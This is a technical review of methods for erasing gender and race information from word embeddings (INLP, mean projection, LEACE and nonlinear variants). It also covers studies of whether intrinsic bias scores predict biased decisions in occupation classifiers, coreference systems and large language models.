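*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) asks whether INLP needs so many rounds. Its method, mean projection, removes the difference between the average female vector and the average male vector. Dev and Phillips had done the same using ten names for each gender, but this paper uses 7,500 words for each.

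INLP's classifier is a support vector machine, whose direction depends mainly on words near the boundary between the groups. An average uses every word, although a few extreme words can distort it. In the experiments, a single mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match that.

| Test on GloVe vectors | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
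| Neural network's accuracy | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| WEAT with names, career and family | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| WEAT with names, mathematics and arts | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| WEAT with names, science and arts | −0.310 | 0.110 |
| Word similarity benchmark (SimLex-999) | 0.489 | 0.385 |

Mean projection changed the embedding less than INLP did. For 40 randomly chosen words, it replaced 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while INLP replaced 43. But INLP brought two of the three WEAT scores closer to zero. It also raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, which is surprising because INLP discards information. One possible explanation is that its later rounds find subtle gender information that a single projection misses.

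To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced the later rounds with random ones. After one mean projection, they removed 34 random directions, and they repeated the procedure 500 times. The average similarity score was 0.478, close to INLP's. The average WEAT score equalled INLP's for career and family, was slightly higher for mathematics, and was near zero for science, where INLP had overshot into the opposite bias. Removing only random directions, without a first step aimed at gender, raised the WEAT scores slightly in most cases.

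The timing of INLP's changes supported the same conclusion. Its similarity score rose mostly between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier was already doing little better than guessing. Its WEAT scores fell to about the level of mean projection within four rounds, rose again, and dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. Haghighatkhah and colleagues concluded that the extra benefits come from having fewer dimensions, and found no evidence that further rounds remove more gender bias.

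The control experiment is convincing about why the WEAT scores fell, but it does not show that the lower scores are spurious. Deleting random dimensions removes some of all the information in the embeddings, including any association the names still have. The random directions were also weighted towards those along which the vocabulary varies most. These partly reflect word frequency, so some of the drop may have little to do with gender. Either way, an engineer who keeps running INLP to improve a WEAT score also removes unrelated information.

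The same timing may explain why two teams got different results from INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, reran it on the same kind of GloVe vectors and found that the career and family association fell only from *d* = 1.69 to *d* = 1.15 (*p* = 0.007). A support vector machine with curved boundaries recovered gender with 94.4% accuracy, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues had reported that the same kind of classifier did no better than chance. Iskander and colleagues stopped once linear classifiers failed, which probably took well under 35 rounds. Their similarity score also fell slightly instead of rising, as expected from a shorter run. If timing does explain the difference, the non-significant results for names in 2020 came from rounds beyond those needed for linear erasure.

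### Why equal averages are enough

A set of vectors is linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the vectors better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every group has the same average vector. This explains why one mean projection could replace 14 rounds.

The proof relies mostly on the fact that a linear classifier's average score for women's names equals the score it would give their average vector. If women's and men's names have the same average vector, both groups therefore get the same average score, whatever the classifier's weights. The penalties used to train classifiers are convex, so varying the scores within a group never gives a lower average penalty than giving every name the group's average score. A linear classifier therefore can't do better than giving every name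 the same score.

Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance between the vectors and the attribute. If *Z* is 1 for women's names and 0 for men's, then for each number *X<sub>i</sub>* in the vector

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,Z)=P(Z=1)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

which is zero only if the average for women's names equals the average for all names.

Many transformations achieve this, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors the least, measured by the average squared distance:

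$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. *P* picks out the part of the rescaled vector that covaries with the attribute, and *W*<sup>+</sup> reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

For two groups, the formula simplifies. If *δ* is the difference between the groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, then

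$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Like mean projection, LEACE shifts each vector along *δ*, but usually by less. Suppose each name's vector has two numbers. Across names, each number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Women's and men's names differ on average only in the first number. Mean projection sets that number to zero, so (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6). LEACE replaces it with the best estimate from the second number, which has no average gender difference. That estimate is half the second number, so the result is (0.3, 0.6). Both methods make the averages for women's and men's names equal.

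LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference is larger when an attribute has many values. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions with LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance.

They also tested LEACE on the biographies. The gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the same erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Guardedness limits how well a linear classifier can predict gender across everyone in the data, but an occupation classifier can still recognize female surgeons less often than male ones.

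### Recovery by other classifiers, and names the eraser has not seen

Two groups can share an average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that erasure leaves each name with a single number: −1 for Amy, 1 for Joan, −3 for John and 3 for Paul. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression, a common linear classifier, gives every name a 50% chance of being a woman's. A classifier that squares the number gets 1 for both women and 9 for both men, so it can classify all four names correctly.

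In this example, a linear classifier can still do better than chance. A cut-off at 2 would classify Paul as a man and the others as women, which is right for three of the four names. The theorem covers the penalty that a classifier minimizes in training, and does not guarantee that every cut-off has an accuracy of 50%.

In practice, nonlinear classifiers can recover far more than linear ones after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) applied LEACE to vectors that four image models had produced from photographs of faces. The study tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and measured how often a classifier ranked a face with the attribute above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. On faces not used to fit the eraser, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903.

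The linear classifiers scored slightly above 0.5 on new data because the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On that data, they scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. Testing the eraser on its own training data will therefore always give a perfect result, which doesn't show how well the eraser works on new data.

If an engineer fits LEACE to two lists of names, the lists' average vectors become identical, and the WEAT gap between them becomes zero for every set of attribute words, apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length 1. But the lists are short, and names that are not on them can keep their associations. Smaller groups of words within two lists can also differ even when the lists' averages match. Mean projection equalized the averages of 7,500 words on each side, but the names in the WEAT lists still had different associations with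 career and family.

He and colleagues show that, when the attribute leaves a strong enough signal, the squared difference remaining on new data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 300 dimensions and 15,000 words, that ratio is 0.02. With the 24 names in Dev and Phillips's racial comparison, it would be 12.5, far too high for a reliable estimate of the groups' averages. An eraser for race would need hundreds or thousands of names, and rare names have poor vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues held back 30% of their words for testing, but they did not separately report how well a classifier could predict the gender of unseen names.

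### What the vectors reveal once the occupation is known

Even when a linear classifier cannot predict an attribute from a whole dataset, one can sometimes predict it within part of that dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a classifier may be unable to predict gender from all the biographies together, yet succeed with nurses' biographies alone.

He and colleagues proved that this is often unavoidable. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for 100 men. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it fails the test of equal averages. One way to pass is to add 0.6 to every man's score. Both groups then average 0.8, but female nurses score 1 and male nurses score 1.6, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score. The other way is to make the score less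 informative about occupation.

By the theorem, if the attribute and the task are associated, linear scores that are informative about the task cannot have equal averages for the two groups both overall and within each occupation. He and colleagues use the term "conditional leakage" for what remains within the occupations.

They measured it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely linked, since 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives ranking scores for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays. TC-LEACE is their own variant, which equalizes the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung:

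| Classifier | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finds the tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detects the collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detects the collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the release would pass two common checks. A linear classifier tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and the best attack that didn't use the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. But a classifier could still often tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. LEACE also made linear detection of the collapsed lung much worse. TC-LEACE avoided most of that loss and leaked about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE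 did.

Some of the leakage could have come from differences between the fitting data and new images, particularly because few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues therefore fitted LEACE on the same images they tested. A linear classifier given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two groups of patients, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 for TC-LEACE. The conflict exists for linear classifiers but is small, and most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear.

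TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong link between task and attribute. On the photographs of faces, where most pairs were weakly linked, its benefit for linear classifiers was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Another method, SPLINCE, removes the vectors' covariance with the attribute while preserving their covariance with the task. He et al. show that it cannot avoid the conflict, because the task information it keeps makes leakage within groups inevitable. For linear classifiers retrained on the erased X-ray vectors, SPLINCE's scores differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

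These experiments involve images, so their numbers do not carry over to word vectors, but the proof applies to any vectors. A hiring program normally knows which occupation an applicant has or wants, and it compares applicants for the same job. An eraser that hides gender across all applicants can leave it detectable within that smaller group.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Iskander and colleagues extended INLP to neural networks to stop classifiers with curved boundaries from predicting gender. Their method trains a network to predict gender, then moves each vector to the network's decision boundary, where the network assigns both genders equal probability. It then repeats the process with a new network. With a linear classifier in place of the network, the method is the same as INLP.

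After this erasure, a support vector machine with curved boundaries predicted gender from GloVe vectors with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 94.4% after INLP. The result is more convincing because the erasure used a different kind of classifier, neural networks. The career and family effect size fell to 0.21, while the word similarity score fell only from 0.400 to 0.387. On the biographies, with BERT vectors, a neural network's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy on occupations fell from 79.9% to 78.8%. The method removed much more gender information than the linear methods, with small losses in word similarity and occupation accuracy, but 69.7% is still well above chance.

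Older nonlinear methods often protected against only one type of classifier. Iskander and colleagues tested one such method, which applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to the vectors and then linear erasure. Their classifier still recovered gender with 96.2% accuracy.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance and to record what was lost along the way. Their program gradually minimizes the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent. Extra terms help preserve other information. They tested it on gender in the biographies and on race in two sets of tweets, using dialect as a sign of the author's race. The best earlier methods left a nonlinear classifier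 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, and Obliviator brought it down to about chance in every case.

The loss of useful information varied with the model and with the data given to the program. Obliviator preserved more when it had the correct occupations to learn from. With vectors from GPT-2, two earlier nonlinear methods reduced the accuracy of occupation predictions almost to chance without fully removing gender. With vectors from a DeepSeek model and the correct occupations, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss depends on how a particular model mixes gender with occupation, rather than being fixed. However, the loss grew when they made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the training tweets.

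Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found a similar trade-off with a method that lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. Removing a few dimensions made gender and race much harder to recover. Strong erasure often required removing many, and past a certain point, removing more did significant damage for little gain. One possible remedy is to separate the attribute from the task before erasing it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, report that this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, while the attribute remained about as recoverable.

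None of these experiments can rule out that a better classifier would recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to decrypt it to find it.

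In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham give conditions for complete erasure. They train one network to compress each vector into a code, and a second to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's gender. A penalty based on HSIC pushes the code to be independent of gender. If the code is fully independent and the reconstruction is perfect, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from the code, and the code keeps as much other information as any code independent of gender could. They report a better balance between erasure and accuracy than Obliviator's, without using occupation labels.

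Training on a finite sample does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of gender, which Simai and colleagues acknowledge is idealized. In the biographies, occupation is worth keeping and is closely associated with gender. The theorem by He and colleagues has a nonlinear version that covers this situation. If vectors are completely independent of gender but still informative about an occupation associated with it, anyone who knows the occupation can learn something about gender from them.

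## Whether leftover associations change decisions

Gender information left in debiased vectors does harm only if a decision-making program uses it, and most of the recovery experiments didn't include such a program. The evidence about decisions comes mainly from studies of programs that predict people's occupations, work out whom a pronoun refers to, or flag hate speech.

### The résumé argument

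The hiring program that Gonen and Goldberg warned about could favor men without being given anyone's gender. Suppose past recruiters preferred men, and many of the men they hired had mentioned *football* on their résumés. A program trained on those decisions learns to reward that word. It would also reward *rugby*, even if that word never appeared in the training résumés, because the two words have similar vectors even after hard debiasing.

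A program could learn to reward *football* even if it treated all words as unrelated, but it needs the vectors to extend that reward to *rugby*. To test the argument, researchers would have to delete names and pronouns from the résumés and train the same program on the same biased decisions three times, once with ordinary vectors, once with debiased vectors, and once with a plain list of the words in each résumé. They would then compare the scores of equally qualified women and men. If both kinds of vectors gave a similar gap and the plain list gave a smaller one, leftover associations would be the likely cause of the difference. If all three gaps were the same, the vectors would have little effect on the gap.

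### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran part of this experiment with biographies instead of résumés. They searched a crawl of the web for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse", and collected 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. A program then predicted each person's occupation from the rest of the biography, and the researchers inferred gender from the pronouns.

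For each occupation, they compared how often the program was right about women and about men. One version, which used a plain list of the words in each biography, recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. If a recruiter used the program to find surgeons, their share of those found would be

$$\frac{0.146\times0.545}{0.146\times0.545+0.854\times0.71}=0.116$$

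or 11.6%. A second round of selection at the same rates would reduce it to about 9%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as *Mrs*, and trained the programs again. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but they still followed the gender balance of each occupation. The table gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and the share of women in it:

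| Input to the program | With names and pronouns | Without |
|---|---|---|
| List of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average of the word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network using word vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 |

*What's in a Name?*, a later article by largely the same team, reports how large the gaps are, which a correlation does not show. It averages them over all the occupations using the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. For a program that used a list of words, deleting names and pronouns lowered this average from 0.173 to 0.111, so nearly two-thirds of the gap remained.

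Other words in the biographies also indicate gender. The team chose 42,000 training biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so that occupation gave no clue to gender, and deleted the names and pronouns. A classifier could still identify the person's gender from the list of words 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time. It relied most on *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. Without pronouns, the network that predicts occupations gave more weight to *women*. Using such clues makes a program more accurate, because a woman is more likely than a man to be a nurse and less likely to be a surgeon. Some of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since women and men in the same occupation can have different specialities.

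These results support only part of Gonen and Goldberg's argument. They show that a program can disadvantage women even after the obvious signs of gender are removed. But the plain list of words, which holds no information about which words are similar, produced about the same correlation as the vectors, so perfectly neutral vectors would not have solved the problem. The labels were also people's real occupations, not the choices of biased recruiters.

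A smaller finding in the appendix bears directly on the step from *football* to *rugby*. The team tested the neural network trained without pronouns on biographies that contained them. It gave *she* more weight than the network trained with pronouns did. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which let the network apply what it had learned about other words to one absent from its training data. But these vectors had not been debiased, and hard debiasing is best at removing links to *she*. Repeating the check with debiased vectors and a word such as *rugby* would test the argument much better.

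### Whether bias scores predict biased decisions

Intrinsic metrics, such as WEAT scores, depend only on the word vectors. Extrinsic metrics measure the decisions of a system that uses the vectors. Debiasing researchers often assume that lowering an intrinsic score also makes decisions fairer.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the original WEAT article, examines how Google Translate handled 50 occupations in languages such as Turkish, which has one pronoun for *he* and *she*. Google Translate used *he* for most of the occupations and *she* for about a quarter, and the gender association of an occupation's GloVe vector predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. But the translator and the vectors may both reflect the same pattern in similar text, so the result does not show that changing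 the vectors would change a translation.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues made less biased and more biased versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings. One method removed up to 5% of the training sentences, such as those that pair *she* with *housekeeper*. The other moved finished vectors closer together or further apart. For each version, they calculated WEAT and trained a program that used the vectors, for a total of hundreds of programs.

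One task was coreference resolution, which WinoBias tests with pronouns. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. A program passes if it is equally accurate whether the right answer fits a stereotype or goes against one. Comparing only overall accuracy for *she* and *he* could miss bias, as Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*. A program could link women to *secretary* correctly 60% of the time and to *doctor* 20%, with the figures reversed for men, and the two averages would be equal.

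The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the program flags) for tweets aimed at different groups.

WEAT and the decisions had a clear positive relationship only in coreference with word2vec, where it was moderate; with fastText there was none. In English hate speech detection, recall correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers altered the finished vectors and negatively when they altered the text, so the two cancelled out. The only test that used names concerned migrants in Spanish tweets, and it also showed no overall relationship. However, names are rare on Twitter because people usually use handles, so that test was unlikely to detect one.

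Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They did not test hard debiasing, but expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing decisions. That expectation was too pessimistic for coreference. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) compiles earlier results for the same coreference system, in which hard debiasing cut the WinoBias gap from 30.2 points to 15.7.

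Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of metric had been measuring different things. One of the WEAT tests compared mathematics with the arts, for example, while WinoBias is about occupations. They made 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias and calculated WEAT twice, once with the standard lists and once with words taken from the data used to test the decisions. The table gives the range of correlations across both kinds of embedding and all the measures of accuracy:

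| Decisions | Words used for WEAT | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | occupations and pronouns from WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, gender | standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | words from the tweets | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, gender | standard lists | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | words from the tweets | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | standard lists of names | −0.17 to 0.08 |

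Matching the words changed the answer completely for coreference. WEAT can therefore predict decisions when it measures the associations those decisions depend on. Matching made little difference for hate speech, where only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant and chance alone would produce about two. Katô and Miyao suggest that the positions of single words in the embedding matter less there because a hateful word does not make a tweet hateful. The racial comparison was also between tweets in different dialects, and an association between names and unpleasant words may have little to do with how a program handles dialect.

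The high correlations show only that direct links to pronouns affect decisions about pronouns. Katô and Miyao used the matched words and their neighbours both to decide how to alter the vectors and to score them. They pushed occupations towards or away from *he* and *she*, then tested the program on sentences in which it had to connect those occupations with those pronouns. The experiment does not isolate the other kind of association, which survives hard debiasing, such as *nurse* with *receptionist* or *Amy* with *family*. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in the F-score on WinoBias.

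Results for language models also depend on the choice of data. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated an intrinsic metric on a different dataset, the metric's strong correlation with several extrinsic metrics disappeared (r² = 0.025). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise warns, in its review of earlier research, that an intrinsic score can change while a system's behaviour stays the same.

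### A test without gendered words

Dawkins built a test, SoWinoBias, for the associations that hard debiasing leaves behind. Sentences in the WinoBias test contain *he* or *she*, so a program can do well once it stops linking pronouns to stereotyped occupations. SoWinoBias uses only *they*, as in "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", where *they* means the nurse. A second set swaps the occupations, so that *they* means the doctor. All the adjectives are stereotypes of women, such as *lovely* and *hysterical*. A program counts as biased if it is more accurate when the adjective describes someone in a typically female occupation. Since no word in the sentences is female or male by definition, any gap in accuracy must come from links among supposedly neutral words.

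Dawkins trained a coreference system with GloVe vectors and with four debiased versions of them. She also trained the system with each set of vectors on the original text plus a copy with the gendered words swapped. The table shows the gap in performance, in percentage points, between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. A negative number means the system did better on sentences that go against the stereotype.

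| Vectors | WinoBias | WinoBias, swapped text added | SoWinoBias | SoWinoBias, swapped text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-Debias | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Hard debiasing removed about three-quarters of the gap on WinoBias but less than a fifth of the gap on SoWinoBias. GN-GloVe nearly closed the gap on WinoBias and slightly widened the one on SoWinoBias. Gonen and Goldberg would predict this pattern if leftover associations affect decisions.

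INLP does not fit that explanation. Of the four methods, it left the least gender information in the vectors. A nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 74.8% accuracy, compared with at least 94% for the other three. INLP also left the weakest association between the adjectives and the typically female occupations, about a quarter of the original. Yet its gap on SoWinoBias was the largest of the five when the training text had no swapped copies. Dawkins concludes that stopping linear classifiers from recovering gender from the vectors is not enough to prevent this kind of bias, and is not necessary when the training text includes swapped copies.

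One likely reason is that the system also got associations from ELMo, a language model whose vectors Dawkins left unchanged. Other parts of the system also affect the gap. RAN-Debias almost eliminated the WinoBias gap in an older program that used only static vectors, but left a gap of 19.6 points in this one.

The test also has weaknesses. Average accuracy with ordinary GloVe vectors was 55.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two people. Every adjective is a stereotype of women, so a program that tended to choose *nurse* over *doctor* would show a gap even if it ignored the adjective. Testing sentences with neutral adjectives would show whether this was happening. Dawkins does not report how much the results vary between training runs, but the jump from 14.3 to 27.0 for hard debiasing suggests they may vary a lot. The broad contrast between the two tests is more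 reliable than the ranking of the methods.

### Using name vectors to correct a program

*What's in a Name?* used the ordinary vectors of people's names as a stand-in for race and gender to reduce bias while training a program to predict occupations. Employers often don't know applicants' race or gender, and the law may restrict their use of that information even to reduce bias, but they usually have applicants' names.

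The program never receives the name as input. The name affects only the penalty that training tries to minimize. In one version, the penalty is

$$L=L_{\text{occupation}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\bigl\|\operatorname{Cov}_c(p,n)\bigr\|$$

Here *p* is the probability that the program assigns to a person's true occupation, *n* is the average of the vectors for the first name and surname, and the covariance is taken over the people in occupation *c*. If *p* is usually 80% for surgeons called John and 60% for surgeons called Mary, it varies with the name vector and the penalty rises. A larger *λ* gives the penalty more weight. Another version sorts the names into clusters and penalizes differences in *p* between them.

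Because the vectors reflect race, gender and age together, nobody has to choose which bias to correct. The finished program doesn't need names at all, so it can also help a woman called Alex, whose name would not reveal her gender. These are the average gaps for the covariance version with *λ* = 2:

| Data | Gender gap before | After | Racial gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of US adults | 0.299 | 0.163 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
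| Biographies | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. The method worked well on the income data, but under unusually favourable conditions. The records had no names, so the team gave each person a made-up name that matched the sex and race on file. The program also had sex and race as direct inputs, and the penalty mainly reduced the weight it gave them.

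The improvement on real biographies was tiny. The cluster version did slightly better, lowering the gender gap to 0.165. It had lowered the gap to 0.05 on the training biographies, but little of that reduction carried over to new ones. The program could choose from more than 11,000 words and seems to have learned a correction that fit only the people in the training data. The racial figures are also rough, because the team had to estimate each person's race from their name.

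The method works only if name vectors keep their associations with race and gender. Without those associations, the penalty would have almost nothing to act on.

### Neutral vectors or fair decisions

Bolukbasi and colleagues prefer neutral vectors by default because embeddings go into many products, and they worry that each one could amplify the stereotypes in the training text. Methods for making decisions fair already existed in 2016, but they start from a known task and a set of people whose gender is on record, and a published embedding comes with neither. Changing the vectors once would protect every later use, including uses by engineers who never think about bias.

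Caliskan-Islam and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty about later uses. They argued that the association between women and certain jobs would be harmful in a program that evaluates applicants, but that a historian needs it to infer from old job advertisements who did the work. Someone who edits the vectors has to decide in advance which associations are prejudice, although views on that differ between cultures and change over time. They cited the stigma attached to mental illness, which word embeddings also reflect, as a case where it is unclear who should decide.

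They called debiasing "fairness through blindness" and warned that prejudice can return through other words. They proposed leaving the vectors alone and controlling how a system acts on them, as Narayanan's blog post also did. Similarly, a person with an implicit bias can still choose to treat others fairly. They acknowledged in the draft that there is no simple algorithm for this and called for a long-term research programme. That is a serious gap, because a company already using biased vectors needs a method it can apply now.

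The biographies support the warning about other words, since deleting names and pronouns left most of the gap. The coreference results also support correcting the system. Adding swapped text to its training data, without changing the vectors, reduced the gap on SoWinoBias from 17.4 to 6.4 points, a larger reduction than any of the four debiased embeddings achieved without swapped text.

But altering the vectors can also help. INLP roughly halved the gender gap on the biographies when the program used fastText vectors, a far larger reduction than the name-based penalty achieved, although it needed gender labels and lowered accuracy somewhat. Combining GN-GloVe with swapped text produced the smallest gap on SoWinoBias, 2.4 points.

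A company with a single hiring tool can measure the tool's decisions and correct them. Someone who publishes an embedding for thousands of unknown uses can change only the vectors or the text used to train them, and changing the vectors may not help. On SoWinoBias, two of the four debiased embeddings gave a wider gap than the original.

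## What bias scores show about current language models

Current language models compute a new vector for *Emily* each time the name appears, and many companies sell access to a model without releasing its vectors. Researchers therefore often test these models by asking questions and comparing the answers for different names. The results depend heavily on the question. Models that refuse to endorse a stereotype may still apply it when they sort words, and some favour the group it disadvantages when they screen résumés.

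### Early tests with sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) put names into plain sentences such as "This is Katie" and ran WEAT on vectors for the whole sentences. On the career and family test, averaged GloVe vectors scored 1.74, while BERT scored 0.08. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) instead used the vector for the name within the sentence. With one version of BERT, the sentence vectors scored −0.74 on that test and the name vectors scored +0.67, so the choice of vector reversed the direction of the association.

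Low scores were hard to interpret. BERT's sentence vectors significantly associated gender with mathematics and the arts (p = 10⁻⁵) but not with science and the arts (p = 0.14), although the two tests cover almost the same stereotype. May and colleagues suggested that cosine similarity may not suit models like BERT, and warned that their test could detect bias but not rule it out.

### Explicit questions and word associations

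Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three standard bias benchmarks. One, BBQ, includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of these ambiguous questions by saying that it did not have enough information. It also did well on the other two benchmarks.

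They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. The prompt lists words about, for example, weddings and offices in random order, and tells the model to write either *Julia* or *Ben* after each one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{family words given to Julia}}{\text{all family words}}+\frac{\text{career words given to Ben}}{\text{all career words}}-1$$

The bias score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, −1 if every word goes against it, and about 0 if the model has no preference. In one version of the test, GPT-4 chose between *girl* and *boy* for seven humanities subjects and seven sciences. It gave *girl* to five of the humanities and *boy* to five of the sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

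Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The strongest racial associations linked the word *black* to negative words, guilt and weapons. Names of African and Arab origin had weaker links to negative words, and names of Asian and Hispanic origin had none. A later study of medical stereotypes, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 responses. The average was highest for race, at 0.61.

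The prompt makes the model choose a name for every word, so even a slight preference can produce the maximum score if it determines every choice. Like WEAT's *d*, the score mostly reflects how consistent a preference is.

Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. They had GPT-4 write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then assign one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia. When it had to recommend one of two candidates for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job, it was more likely to choose the White candidate as the executive.

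*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Bai, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when the question concerned only one person. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in the association score, which tracked decisions better than an embedding-based measure did.

That comparison gave the association test an advantage. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, not from GPT-4. GPT-4 also took the association test and made the decision in the same prompt, so its test answers could have influenced its decision.

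### Names, colours and reasoning

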